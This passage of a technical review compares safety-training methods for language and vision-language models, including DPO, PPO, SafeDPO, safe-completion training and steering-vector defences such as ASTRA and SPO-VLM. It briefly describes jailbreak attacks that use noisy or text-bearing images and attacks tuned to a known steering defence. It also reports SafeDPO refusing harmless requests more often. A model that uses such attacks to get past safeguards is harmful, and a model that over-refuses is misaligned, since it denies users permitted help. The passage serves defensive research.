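The DPO loss is zero whenever b is zero and a is not. A policy with probabilities 0.1, 0 and 0.9 therefore has zero loss, even though 90% of the time it gives a response that nobody has judged. PPO can't learn this policy, because its penalty for producing a response with zero reference probability is infinite.

Real language models don't give any response a probability of zero, and DPO starts training at the reference policy, so it won't necessarily go this far. Xu and colleagues saw a milder version in a simulation with eight prompts and eight responses, where DPO raised the probability of a response from 0.11 to 0.23 even though it was missing from the preference pairs. In safety training, the missing response could be a differently worded harmful answer. If that answer became common, on-policy training would probably generate it at some point, and a good judge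 would give it a low score.

Xu and colleagues then compared DPO and PPO on PKU-SafeRLHF with Llama-2-7B. Their labels favoured the more helpful response when both were safe and the safer one otherwise. They also tested iterative DPO. In each round, the model generates new responses, a learned reward model labels them, and DPO trains on the resulting pairs. The trained model becomes the reference for the next round. Evaluation models not used in training scored the results. The table reports helpfulness relative to Beaver, a model released by the developers of Safe RLHF.

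| Training | Responses | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | stored | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after fine-tuning on safe responses | stored | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs in which both responses are unsafe | stored | 80.8% | +2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs in which both are safe | stored | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | new | 86.7% | −3.22 |
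| Iterative DPO, round 4 | new | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | new | 99.5% | +1.69 |
| PPO after fine-tuning on safe responses | new | 99.6% | +4.47 |

In the plain comparison, DPO scored 55.4% and PPO scored 99.5%. A better starting model and a better choice of pairs raised DPO's score by 40 points with no change in the loss, so most of PPO's apparent advantage had nothing to do with how either method treats tokens.

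Iterative DPO closed the remaining gap in safety, reaching 99.9%. It still compares whole responses, so token-level advantages and ratios weren't necessary for this result. Moving from DPO to iterative DPO keeps all six quantities at the same level, but it doesn't isolate the effect of new responses, because a reward model also replaced the dataset's labels and the reference policy changed every round.

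PPO remained far ahead in helpfulness. Token-level rewards can't explain this, because Xu and colleagues gave PPO a single score for each response. The experiment didn't control for the two methods' differences in the compared log-probabilities, the importance ratio, the advantage and the penalty, so it doesn't show which of these made PPO more helpful.

### SafeDPO

SafeDPO selects preference pairs by a fixed procedure. Kim and colleagues aim to give unsafe responses zero probability, which is stricter than Safe RLHF's aim of keeping the average cost acceptable. They set the reward of every unsafe response to minus infinity. In the best-policy formula, exp(−∞) is zero, so the best policy never gives an unsafe response and still favours the more helpful of the safe ones. This requires the reference policy to give at least one safe response a reasonable probability, and a plain refusal usually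 meets that condition.

With these rewards, a safe response always beats an unsafe one. A developer can therefore correct the stored pairs without training a reward model or a cost model. Each pair needs a helpfulness preference and a binary label h for each response, where 0 means safe and 1 means unsafe. The procedure has three cases:

- If the preferred response is safe, the pair stays as it is.
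- If the preferred response is unsafe and the rejected one is safe, the two swap places.
- If both responses are unsafe, the pair is dropped from the training set.

Suppose a user asks how to get into a neighbour's wireless network. Annotators may have marked detailed instructions as more helpful than a refusal, in which case SafeDPO swaps the pair so that the refusal is preferred. The 2025 version of SafeDPO kept pairs with two unsafe responses in their original order. The 2026 version drops these pairs, and Xu and colleagues had already found that doing so helps.

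The final step adds an offset Δ to the DPO loss:

L = −log σ( βM − Δ · (h⁻ − h⁺) )

Here h⁺ and h⁻ are the labels after any swap. The bracket h⁻ − h⁺ equals 1 for a safe response paired with an unsafe one and 0 for two safe responses, so the offset affects only mixed pairs. In the earlier example, with β = 0.1 and a margin of 2.0, DPO gave every token a weight of 0.045. With Δ = 2, the weight rises to 0.1 × σ(1.8) = 0.086, and it falls to 0.05 only when the margin reaches 20. With the offset, training keeps widening a mixed pair's margin for longer, but every token in the pair still has the same weight, so SafeDPO is a sequence-level method like DPO.

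Kim and colleagues prove that the offset doesn't change the best policy. That policy gives unsafe responses zero probability, so the margin on a mixed pair is infinite and stays infinite after subtracting a finite offset. Actual training stops long before that point, so the offset can still affect the result. *BSO* (2026), which proposes a competing method, calls the offset a heuristic that doesn't follow from the objective. In practice, safety was high for every offset Δ from 0 to 20, but Δ = 50 made the model less helpful.

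The main experiment trained a fine-tuned Alpaca-7B model on about 27,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. On roughly 3,000 test prompts, a cost model rated about 97% of SafeDPO's responses safe, and GPT-4 rated all of them safe. Kim and colleagues also tried DPO on only the pairs whose preferred response was already safe. This was much less effective, probably because it discards the pairs that SafeDPO swaps, in which an unsafe response that was originally preferred becomes the rejected one.

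Safe RLHF started from the same fine-tuned model but trained on new responses, so it offers another comparison of offline and on-policy training. Five annotators rated two responses from each model to 100 questions:

| Method | Training responses | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned starting model | – | 0.43 | 0.868 |
| Safe RLHF | new | 0.932 | 0.497 |
| SafeDPO | stored | 0.943 | 0.499 |

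A difference of 0.011 in safety on 200 responses is too small to rank the two methods, but it suggests that stored pairs can be enough on prompts like those in the training set. The comparison has the same uncontrolled quantities as Xu and colleagues' comparison of PPO with DPO. Safe RLHF also used harmlessness preferences that SafeDPO doesn't need. On another set of prompts, SafeDPO was safer than Safe RLHF but refused more harmless requests.

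The annotators found the starting model by far the most helpful, whereas GPT-4 had given SafeDPO the highest helpfulness score. Kim and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 rates safe responses as more helpful because they are safe. A developer who relies on such a judge to score both safety and helpfulness could miss a loss of helpfulness.

### Whose responses go into the pairs

Stored responses can still come from the model being trained. Wang and colleagues tested how much the source of the responses matters by training six models with the same DPO loss on the same 10,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. In one condition, GPT-4o wrote the preferred response and the model being trained wrote the rejected one. In another, the model being trained wrote several responses and a reward model picked the best and the worst. In a third, the reward model picked from the responses of eleven models. The table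 gives attack success rates on 100 harmful prompts, judged by GPT-4o.

| Model | GPT-4o's response preferred | Dataset's human-labelled pairs | Reward model picks from eleven models | Reward model picks from the model's own responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 53% | 22% | 25% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56% | 27% | 30% | 16% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 30% | 4% | 4% | 1% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 52% | 25% | 5% | 3% |
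| Qwen-2-7B | 66% | 35% | 30% | 27% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 66% | 41% | 39% | 29% |

Pairs made entirely from the model's own responses gave the lowest rate every time, and preferring GPT-4o's responses was far worse. Wang and colleagues conclude that models learn safety best from their own outputs. The largest gaps don't establish this, because the labelling method also changed. In the GPT-4o condition, GPT-4o's responses were labelled better by a fixed rule, while in the own-response condition a reward model compared the texts.

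The last two columns are a fairer comparison because a reward model does the labelling in both. The model's own responses still do better in all six rows, but by only 2 to 15 points. With 100 test prompts, only the gaps for the two Llama models are clearly larger than chance would produce. All six quantities stay constant throughout the experiment, so even these smaller gaps come from the data alone.

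Wang and colleagues' account of the GPT-4o condition is plausible. The training loss dropped almost to zero within the first few steps, and a simple linear classifier could separate GPT-4o's responses from the model's own almost perfectly. The model could apparently satisfy the loss by telling the two sources apart by style. It would then learn little about harm, because DPO gives little weight to pairs whose loss is already low. Once the loss on a pair is down to 0.01, the weight on its tokens is about a hundredth of β. Which cue the model used is unclear. In a similar condition with human-chosen preferred responses, matching the responses' lengths and relevance and cleaning up their formatting left the attack success rate between 49% and 60%, compared with 51% before.

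The shape of the loss can also matter when the data stay the same and every loss works at the response level. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, trained models from eight families on PKU-SafeRLHF with three offline losses of this kind. DPO and SafeDPO made the models much harder to attack. IPO, which pulls the margin towards a fixed target instead of rewarding ever larger margins, made them only slightly safer. Each method used its published default settings, so better tuning might narrow the difference.

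*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trains an attacking model, which rewrites prompts, against a defending model, which has to answer them safely. A judge compares the responses. Training was considerably more stable when it included responses from outside the current policy than when it used only newly generated, on-policy responses.

### Safe-completion training

OpenAI's safe-completion training, used for GPT-5, changes what the judge assesses. Earlier refusal training rewarded the model for correctly deciding whether to comply or refuse, a decision that depended on the prompt's apparent intent. When Yuan and colleagues reworded the pyrotechnics request to sound slightly more suspicious, o3 refused it outright, although both versions asked for the same information.

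Training has two stages. Supervised fine-tuning first teaches the model to consult a written safety policy and choose between a direct answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. Reinforcement learning then scores each final response y with two reward models:

r(x, y) = h(x, y) × s(x, y)

Here h is helpfulness, not SafeDPO's safety label, and s is compliance with the policy, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A fully helpful answer with s = 0 gets a reward of 0. A bare refusal might have s = 1 and h = 0.1, for a reward of 0.1, while a refusal that points the user to safety standards and licensed professionals might have h = 0.6, for a reward of 0.6. A helpful answer with a minor violation, say h = 0.9 and s = 0.5, gets 0.45. The reward therefore favours more helpful refusals, whereas a reward for the correct decision doesn't. The prompt still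 affects the reward, because the policy requires a refusal when the user states a clear intent to cause harm.

Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in the type of safety training, then tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. Safe-completion training made responses safer on dual-use prompts, where the user's intent is unclear. The two models were similarly safe on harmless and malicious prompts, though the safe-completion model was slightly less safe on malicious requests about illegal activity. Its unsafe responses tended to be less severe. Its helpfulness on malicious prompts was more than one point higher on a four-point scale, but some of this gain comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal 1 and useful alternatives 3.

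Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, compared the two versions on 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. GPT-5 Thinking showed larger gains over o3, and its safety rose by 9 points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, but those two models differ in much more than their safety training.

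Both versions in the controlled comparison learn from judgements of complete responses, so the reward stays at the sequence level and only what it measures changes. Much of what a safety method achieves may depend on the judge's criteria. *ALTSTEER* (2026) pursues a similar aim with activation steering. It keeps the model's boundary between answering and refusing, but shifts refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives.

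## Refining a safety steering vector with whole-response rewards

A score for a complete response can be used to train a steering vector, just as it can be used to train a model's weights. SPO-VLM, which Wu and colleagues presented at the Asian Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, does this to protect vision-language models, which take an image and text together. Images expose these models to two additional kinds of attack. In a perturbation-based attack, the attacker adds noise to an ordinary picture and tunes the noise until the model complies with harmful requests. In a structure-based attack, the picture shows or spells out the harmful request, and the text asks the model to explain the picture's content.

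Stage I of the defence computes a steering vector from average activations, and Stage II refines it by reinforcement learning while the model's weights stay frozen. Wu and colleagues write that Stage II directly optimises the log-probability of the full response.

### ASTRA, the competing method

The main baseline is ASTRA, a steering defence that Wang, Wang and Zhang (2024) introduced in *Steering Away from Harm*. It does not train on responses. The vision-language model splits an attacker's image into visual tokens, and ASTRA hides random subsets of them. For each subset, it measures how likely the model is to begin its answer to a harmful request with "Sure". A linear model fitted to these measurements identifies the visual tokens that contribute most to compliance. The steering vector u is the average activation with the whole image minus the average activation with those tokens hidden,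 so it points in the harmful direction.

ASTRA subtracts part of u from the activation h of each newly generated token:

h ← h − α · max(c, 0) · ‖h‖ · u / ‖u‖

The bars denote a vector's length, and c is the cosine of the angle between u and h − h₀, where h₀ is an average activation from ordinary inputs. A cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and negative when the angle is wider. With α = 7, a cosine of 0.05 produces a shift 35% as long as h, while a cosine of zero or less leaves h unchanged. Most harmless inputs should have a cosine of zero or less, which is how ASTRA avoids the damage that a constant vector does.

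In Wang, Wang and Zhang's own tests on Qwen2-VL-7B, ASTRA cut the attack success rate on noisy images from 67–76% to 5–18%, depending on noise strength. With ASTRA, the model complied with 74.0% of harmless prompts designed to detect over-refusal, compared with 73.6% without it. ASTRA was much less effective against an attacker who knew the steering vector and tuned new images on the defended model, with 58–69% of those attacks succeeding.

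### Stage I adds three computed vectors

SPO-VLM starts from three difference-in-means vectors, one for each of three datasets. RealToxicityPrompts contains openings that tend to draw toxic continuations, while AdvBench and Anthropic_Harmful contain harmful requests. Stage I takes a weighted sum of the vectors:

v = 0.5 v₁ + 0.4 v₂ + 0.4 v₃

In two dimensions, the vectors (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) would give (1.4, 1.2). The formula doesn't scale the three vectors to the same length first, so a long vector with a weight of 0.4 can contribute more than a short one with a weight of 0.5.

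The weights printed in the paper are the same for every prompt, although Wu and colleagues call this construction adaptive. They apply the steering at layer 14 in the 7-billion-parameter model and at layer 20 in the two 13-billion-parameter models, the same layers as ASTRA.

### Stage II trains the vector

Stage II uses a dataset in which each entry has a text prompt, an image, a response y⁺ that shows the desired behaviour and a response y⁻ that shows the undesired behaviour. In the formulas below, x stands for the prompt and image together. The reward has two parts:

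R = R_tox + R_img

The first comes from Detoxify, a classifier that gives a text a toxicity score between 0 and 1:

R_tox(y) = 2 · ( exp(−k · toxicity(y)) − 0.5 )

The constant k sets how fast the reward drops. With k = 5, a response with no toxicity earns +1, one with a toxicity of 0.14 earns about 0, and one with a toxicity of 1 earns −0.99. The second part is meant to keep the model's text faithful to the image:

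R_img = −cos(I, C)

Here I is the average hidden state of the image's tokens and C is the average hidden state of a caption's tokens.

A small two-layer critic network reads the model's final hidden states and predicts the expected reward V(x) for the input. The advantage is A = R − V(x). SPO-VLM therefore has one prediction and one advantage for the whole response, unlike ordinary PPO, which has them for each token.

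The next formula compares the steered model, π_v, with the unsteered one, π₀:

ρ = π_v(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) − π_v(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)

Wu and colleagues call ρ the ratio and put it into PPO's clipped loss:

L = −E[ min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ) ]

The clip function leaves ρ unchanged if it is between 1 − ε and 1 + ε and otherwise replaces it with the nearer bound. Each update changes v to reduce L, and a separate loss trains the critic.

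These formulas supply the SPO-VLM entries missing from the comparison of methods above. The preference labels, the compared probabilities, the ratio and the advantage all apply to whole responses, and the loss has no penalty for moving away from the reference policy. On paper, the "sequence-level" label fits SPO-VLM better than it fits most methods.

### Problems in the printed objective

The code used in the experiments may differ from the published formulas, and the results suggest that training helped. But implementing the formulas exactly as printed would cause several problems.

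PPO's importance ratio equals 1 before the first update, so clipping it to a range centred on 1 limits how far the policy can move. SPO-VLM's ρ is the difference between two ratios. When v is zero, the steered and unsteered models are identical, so both ratios are 1 and ρ is 0.

Suppose that ε = 0.2, a common setting in PPO, and that the advantage is −1. At ρ = 0, the two terms inside the minimum are 0 × (−1) = 0 and 0.8 × (−1) = −0.8. The smaller is −0.8, a constant, so v gets no gradient. In ordinary PPO this would be correct, because a ratio below 0.8 means that the response has already lost more than a fifth of its probability. Here, however, the gradient is zero before steering has changed anything. With an advantage of +1, the terms are 0 and 0.8, so the loss uses the unclipped term and training pushes ρ upwards.

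| Value of ρ | Advantage above zero | Advantage below zero |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | training raises ρ | no gradient |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | training raises ρ | training lowers ρ |
| Above 1.2 | no gradient | training lowers ρ |

Stage II starts from the Stage I vector instead of zero, so ρ could start at any value, and long responses make extreme values likely. If steering makes each token of a 100-token response 5% likelier, the whole response becomes 1.05¹⁰⁰ ≈ 131 times as likely. If it makes each token 5% less likely, the ratio is 0.006. Even if y⁻ has become almost impossible, ρ passes 1.2 once each of the 100 tokens in y⁺ is about 0.2% likelier. After that, a good response no longer changes the vector, and a bad one pushes it back towards where it came from. Length-normalised ratios, which average over a response's tokens, avoid this problem.

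It would also help to define ρ as the difference between the logarithms of the two ratios. ρ would then be exactly DPO's margin with the unsteered model as the reference policy, and the 100-token response would contribute 4.9 to it instead of 131. This definition would also fit the text better, which mentions log-probabilities although the formula contains none. The clipping range would still need to change, because the margin is also 0 when v is zero.

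The image reward puts a minus sign before the cosine between image and caption, so the best match gets the lowest reward. The formula also doesn't contain the response. Unless the steered model writes the caption, y⁺ and y⁻ get the same image reward, and the critic, which receives the same image, can learn to predict that reward and subtract it from the advantage. Such a reward could not teach the model to describe images faithfully.

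It is also unclear which response receives the toxicity reward. The text describes the current policy generating responses, but the algorithm only draws stored pairs from the dataset. If the code scored new responses and computed ρ on stored ones, the score of a new response would determine the update for the stored ones. If it scored the stored harmful response, a low score would give a negative advantage and push ρ down, making the harmful response more likely relative to the safe one. For the same reason, it is unclear whether SPO-VLM is an offline or an on-policy method.

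### Results on three models

Wu and colleagues tested SPO-VLM on three open vision-language models. In the table, the toxicity scores and attack success rates are percentages, and lower is better. The last four columns measure how well the model understands images, and higher is better.

| Model and defence | Toxicity | ASR, AdvBench | ASR, Anthropic_Harmful | MM-Vet | SQA | CogVLM | MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
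| MiniGPT-4-13B, none | 38.18 | 19.19 | 73.50 | 32.58 | 68.10 | 74 | 1742 |
| MiniGPT-4-13B, ASTRA | 10.21 | 5.93 | 4.87 | 17.70 | 65.35 | 69 | 1086 |
| MiniGPT-4-13B, SPO-VLM | 9.28 | 4.77 | 3.21 | 31.11 | 66.20 | 70 | 1370 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, none | 30.65 | 75.00 | 55.17 | 49.13 | 79.13 | 41 | 1630 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, ASTRA | 14.18 | 7.69 | 5.17 | 48.66 | 80.99 | 45 | 685 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, SPO-VLM | 11.54 | 6.38 | 4.48 | 49.80 | 81.82 | 51 | 1753 |
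| LLaVA-v1.5-13B, none | 85.74 | 36.80 | 74.00 | 28.60 | 74.38 | 59 | 1560 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-13B, ASTRA | 81.44 | 5.76 | 24.13 | 14.90 | 56.03 | 56 | 1320 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-13B, SPO-VLM | 50.37 | 4.39 | 12.18 | 20.19 | 60.37 | 55 | 1489 |

SPO-VLM has the best result in every safety column for every model and improves greatly on the unmodified models. It also has lower attack success rates than ASTRA on MM-SafetyBench, a collection of structure-based attacks used to test whether the defence also works against a different kind of attack.

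SPO-VLM's lead over ASTRA is less secure. On AdvBench it is between 1.2 and 1.4 points, which would be one or two prompts on a test set of 110, the size Wang, Wang and Zhang used for their jailbreak experiments. On toxicity, SPO-VLM leads by 11.55 points on average, but about 90% of that comes from LLaVA.

SPO-VLM's advantage over ASTRA on LLaVA depends on ASTRA performing much worse in Wu and colleagues' tests than in its developers' own. In the supplement to *Steering Away from Harm* (2025), ASTRA reduces LLaVA's toxicity from about 84–86% to between 25% and 43%. Wu and colleagues measured 81.44% with ASTRA and 50.37% with SPO-VLM, which is still worse than any of the original ASTRA figures. The visual scores also disagree. Wu and colleagues found that ASTRA nearly halved MiniGPT-4's score on MM-Vet, a test with open-ended questions about images, whereas Wang, Wang and Zhang found a slight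 rise, from 19.40 to 20.62. Different attack images, prompts or test samples could explain the discrepancies. Until someone resolves them, the comparison with the unmodified models is more reliable.

SPO-VLM had mixed effects on visual performance compared with the unmodified models. Qwen2-VL improved on all four visual tests, while MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA got worse on all four. Some losses were large: LLaVA lost 14 points on SQA and more than a quarter of its MM-Vet score, and MiniGPT-4 lost a fifth of its MME score. SPO-VLM usually harmed visual performance less than ASTRA did. Wu and colleagues write that it beats ASTRA on every visual test for LLaVA, but their table shows it a point behind on CogVLM.

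Wu and colleagues do not report testing for over-refusal or against attacks tuned to the defended model, although the ASTRA experiments did both. Attack success could therefore have fallen partly because the model refuses a broader range of requests. The visual tests would reveal this only if the model also refused ordinary questions about pictures.

### How much each stage contributes

An ablation, an experiment that removes part of a method to see what that part contributes, separates the two stages on Qwen2-VL-7B.

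| | Toxicity | ASR, AdvBench | ASR, Anthropic_Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 30.65 | 75.00 | 55.17 |
| Stage I only | 20.97 | 10.96 | 5.09 |
| Stages I and II | 11.54 | 6.38 | 4.48 |

Stage I, which uses a weighted sum of computed vectors and no reinforcement learning, accounts for 93% of the total fall in jailbreak attack success on AdvBench and 99% on Anthropic_Harmful. On toxicity, each stage accounts for about half of the improvement.

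These shares slightly understate Stage II's effect, because few successful attacks were left for it to prevent. It removed 42% of the remaining successful attacks on AdvBench and 12% on Anthropic_Harmful, compared with 45% of the remaining toxicity.

Stage II's largest gain, in toxicity, is the weakest evidence of improved safety because Detoxify supplies both the training reward and the evaluation score. Some of that gain could come from wording that Detoxify scores favourably, and, as the pyrotechnics example showed, a toxicity classifier can miss dangerous content in polite language. The fall in attack success on AdvBench from 10.96% to 6.38% is better evidence that Stage II makes the model safer, because a different classifier, from the HarmBench test suite, judges whether an attack succeeded. However, this is a single result of 4.6 percentage points on one model.

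Wu and colleagues give a starting toxicity of 30.65% for the unmodified Qwen2-VL, but Wang, Wang and Zhang report exactly 30.65% for MiniGPT-4 with harmless images, and 38.52% for Qwen2-VL. The match may be a coincidence. An error in Wu and colleagues' figure would change Stage I's share of the toxicity reduction, but not Stage II's reduction from 20.97% to 11.54%.

The ablation reports no visual scores, so it can't show whether Stage II protected the model's vision, which was one of its two purposes. It also compares the refined vector only with an unrefined one, and any other reasonable way of training on the same reward might have produced a similar gain. Wu and colleagues didn't train the same vector with ordinary token-level PPO or with DPO. They discuss BiPO, Cao and colleagues' method for training steering vectors on preference pairs, as an influence, but didn't include it in the comparison.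 The experiment therefore supports the claim that Stage II helps, but doesn't show whether whole-response optimisation is the reason. Testing that would mean replacing the whole-response ratio with token ratios while keeping the starting vector, data, reward and number of updates fixed.

### Steering vectors trained by reinforcement learning on other tasks

Research outside safety gives a better idea of what reinforcement learning can do with a steering vector. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) froze four language models and trained one vector per layer on mathematics problems. Each model generated several solutions to each problem and received a reward for those with the correct final answer. The paper compares this method with training all the weights and with LoRA, which trains small additions to the weight matrices. The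 table shows the percentage of MATH test problems solved after training on MATH problems.

| Model | Untrained | Steering vectors | LoRA | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 | 51.4 | 53.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.7 | 65.3 | 69.4 | 70.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.8 | 22.1 | 24.3 | 27.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32.5 | 50.8 | 50.4 | 52.4 |

The vectors achieved most of the gain from training all the weights, and on one model they did better than full training. Sinii and colleagues take this as evidence that reinforcement learning mainly strengthens abilities the model already has. The same may well be true of refusal in a safety-trained model, which would help explain why a vector is enough to produce refusal.

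Their training is sequence-level in a much simpler sense than SPO-VLM's. According to the follow-up by Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, the update is the REINFORCE formula from the background section, with the average reward of the responses to the same prompt as the baseline. It uses no ratio or clipping, so none of the problems with ρ arise.

In *Label-Free Steering*, Vakada, Li and Ji (2026) extended this to a vision-language model and removed the need for correct answers. Their reward is +1 when a response agrees with the most common answer among the model's own attempts and −1 when it doesn't. They used GRPO and trained only about 100,000 parameters. Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct improved from 73.6% to 78.3% on questions about diagrams (AI2D), from 37.5% to 43.4% on visual logic puzzles (LogicVista) and from 61.6% to 65.4% on mathematics with pictures (MathVista).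 Training all the weights gave higher scores on AI2D and LogicVista but a lower score on MathVista. Whole-response rewards can therefore improve a frozen model's use of images if the reward depends on the model's answer. SPO-VLM's image reward, as printed, doesn't depend on it.

The choice of layer also affects how well a vector trains. Sinii and colleagues trained single vectors at one layer at a time. Most layers gave a real improvement, but none matched a full set of vectors when the models sampled their answers. Vakada and colleagues suggest that layers differ because the improvement guaranteed by a small training step depends on the length of the part of the full gradient that the trainable parameters can use. Across nine single-layer vectors of equal size, this length varied by orders of magnitude and had a rank correlation of 0.92 with how well each vector trained. SPO-VLM trains its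 vector at the same layer where ASTRA applies a vector computed without training, but a layer that suits a computed vector may not be the best one for reinforcement learning.

In *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained one such vector per layer to imitate a model already trained with reinforcement learning. On most tasks, this recovered over 85% of that model's gain. Imitating models trained in other ways worked much less well, and fixed vectors near the output also did badly. Results at those late layers improved when the vector's strength could vary from token to token, an adjustment that a constant vector can't make regardless of the loss used to train it.

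*RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (Meral, Oktay and colleagues, 2026) compares computed and trained vectors in image generators. The study took six models that reinforcement learning had improved and tried to reproduce the gains by adding constant vectors to the activations of the original models. Vectors computed as the average difference in activations between the two versions recovered 12% to 79% of the gain, while vectors trained to reproduce the improved model's output recovered 90% to 96%. Vectors that started at zero and were trained on the reward alone produced slightly larger gains than training the weights, both in drawing legible text and on a score for human preference.

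The averages fell short for different reasons on the two tasks. For the preference score, the average had nearly the right direction but was too short, and lengthening it closed about 60% of the gap to the trained vectors. For legible text, the average had the wrong direction, since the part of the trained vectors perpendicular to it kept 96% of the gain. Stage II of SPO-VLM could likewise be improving the vector's direction or just making it longer. Rescaling the Stage I vector to the final vector's length and repeating the safety tests would distinguish the two and take very little work.

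Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026), in *Policy Gradient Steering*, give a case where averaging is bound to fail. A small network moves through a grid and can reach its goal by an upper or a lower route. At the square where the routes split, its activation is the same whichever way it then goes, so the difference between the two averages there is exactly zero. Averages over whole journeys do differ, but they describe the squares that the network visits after choosing. Poupart and colleagues instead build the vector from gradients:

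v = E[ (Gₜ − b) · ∇ₕ log π(aₜ | oₜ) ]

Here aₜ is the action taken after observation oₜ, Gₜ is the reward from that step onwards, b is a baseline and ∇ₕ is the gradient with respect to the activation. The probability of taking the upper route was 43% without steering, 41% with a difference-in-means vector and 82% with this one.

Similarly, a language model's activation at the end of a prompt is the same whether it goes on to sample a refusal or a harmful answer, so contrasting the two responses at that point would give a difference of zero. Safety vectors avoid this by contrasting different prompts, but they may then capture what the prompts are about instead of what makes the model refuse. A reward on responses can correct for this. Poupart and colleagues also added together vectors for three chess tactics, and performance on each tactic improved more than it did with that tactic's vector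 alone. This mildly supports summing vectors in Stage I, although nobody has checked whether SPO-VLM's three vectors help or hinder one another.

None of these studies compares whole-response with token-level optimisation of a vector, but two of their findings are relevant to the difference. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Sinii and colleagues found that the vector at the last layer works mostly on the first token of the response, where it makes the word "To" more likely. Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, without steering, produced about 75% of that vector's gain. Training rewarded the whole solution and gave every token the same advantage, yet it mainly changed one token. Whether an objective applies to whole responses or to individual tokens therefore doesn't determine where in the response its effect will appear.

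Cai and colleagues compared the gradients that different tokens contribute to a steering vector. At low and middle layers, the average cosine similarity between two tokens' gradients was only 0.019, so the gradients point in almost unrelated directions but share a small common component. Summed over thousands of tokens, that component can still dominate, which would explain why weighting tokens equally works at all. But a method that gave more weight to certain tokens, such as those that begin a refusal, could produce a noticeably different vector.

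*Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) does single out such tokens. It repairs vectors that steer some other behaviour and weaken refusals as a side effect. Its safety loss uses only tokens that indicate a refusal, and penalises the vector for making them less likely on harmful prompts. Two further terms preserve the vector's intended effect and limit refusals of harmless prompts. The loss is computed from next-token probabilities, so it needs no judge. Applying this loss and a whole-response reward to the same starting vector would nearly provide the comparison missing from SPO-VLM. The reward would also have to measure refusal, because with a toxicity reward the two methods would differ in their goal as well as in whether they score tokens or whole responses.

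## Steering vectors trained on preference pairs or by token prediction

SPO-VLM needs a reward for each response, but a developer can also train a steering vector directly on stored text. Researchers use three main losses for this. One is computed on single tokens, and the other two compare whole responses. Since all three train a steering vector, comparing them is a fairly direct test of whether the choice between token-level and sequence-level optimisation matters.

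### Three losses for one vector

Token prediction is supervised fine-tuning applied to a vector. The developer collects responses that show the desired behaviour, such as refusals, and minimises

L = −Σₜ log π_v(y⁺ₜ | x, y⁺₁, …, y⁺ₜ₋₁)

where π_v is the steered model. Like all supervised fine-tuning, it is token-level throughout and uses no rejected responses.

BiPO, short for Bi-directional Preference Optimization, is the version of DPO that Cao and colleagues designed for vectors. The unsteered model serves as the reference policy, so the margin M(v) measures how far adding v favours the preferred response over the rejected one. For each batch, BiPO draws a sign d, either +1 or −1 with equal probability, and steers with dv:

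L = −log σ( dβ · M(dv) )

When d is −1, the model runs with the vector reversed and the loss favours the rejected response instead. This trains a single vector to strengthen a behaviour when added and weaken it when subtracted.

The sign makes no difference for a very short vector, because the margin is then roughly proportional to v, so M(−v) = −M(v) and both signs give the same loss. The sign starts to matter when reversing the vector no longer exactly reverses the margin. Suppose v is a single number and the margin is 3v + v². At v = 1 the margin is 4, but with the vector reversed it is −2. BiPO therefore alternates between gaps of 4 and 2, which reduces the influence of effects that work in only one direction.

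RePS, or Reference-free Preference Steering, comes from Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, a different team from the developers of SPO-VLM. It compares average log-probabilities per token. With n⁺ and n⁻ as the lengths of the two responses, the comparison is

D = (w / n⁺) · log π_v(y⁺ | x) − (1 / n⁻) · log π_v(y⁻ | x)

and the first half of the loss is −log σ(D). The weight w comes from the unsteered model π₀:

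w = max( log π₀(y⁻ | x) − log π₀(y⁺ | x), 1 )

So RePS isn't entirely free of a reference model, although the reference no longer appears as a log-ratio in the comparison.

The second half of the loss trains the vector for suppression. It swaps the roles of the two responses and, instead of adding v, removes the part of the activation that points along it:

h ← h − max(h · v, 0) · v / ‖v‖²

If v = (2, 0) and h = (3, 1), the result is (0, 1). An activation that already points away from v stays as it is.

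When the weight w is large, the first half of RePS, as printed, can become almost the same as token prediction with an average over tokens. Suppose that both responses have 100 tokens and that the unsteered model gives the preferred one a log-probability of −200 and the rejected one −60. Then w = 140, and D starts at 140 × (−2) + 0.6 = −279.4. At that value the sigmoid is fully saturated, and the preferred response gets 140 times the weight of the rejected one. Large values of w are normal in RePS's main experiments, where the preferred responses are deliberately odd, such as an explanation of fixed assets in the language of biochemistry. When the preferred response is a short refusal and the rejected one is a long harmful answer, w will often be 1, because the refusal's log-probability is a sum over fewer tokens.

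| | Token prediction | BiPO | RePS (first half) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | desired responses | preference pairs | preference pairs |
| Log-probabilities | a separate term per token | sum over the response | average over the response |
| Sigmoid | – | one per pair | one per pair |
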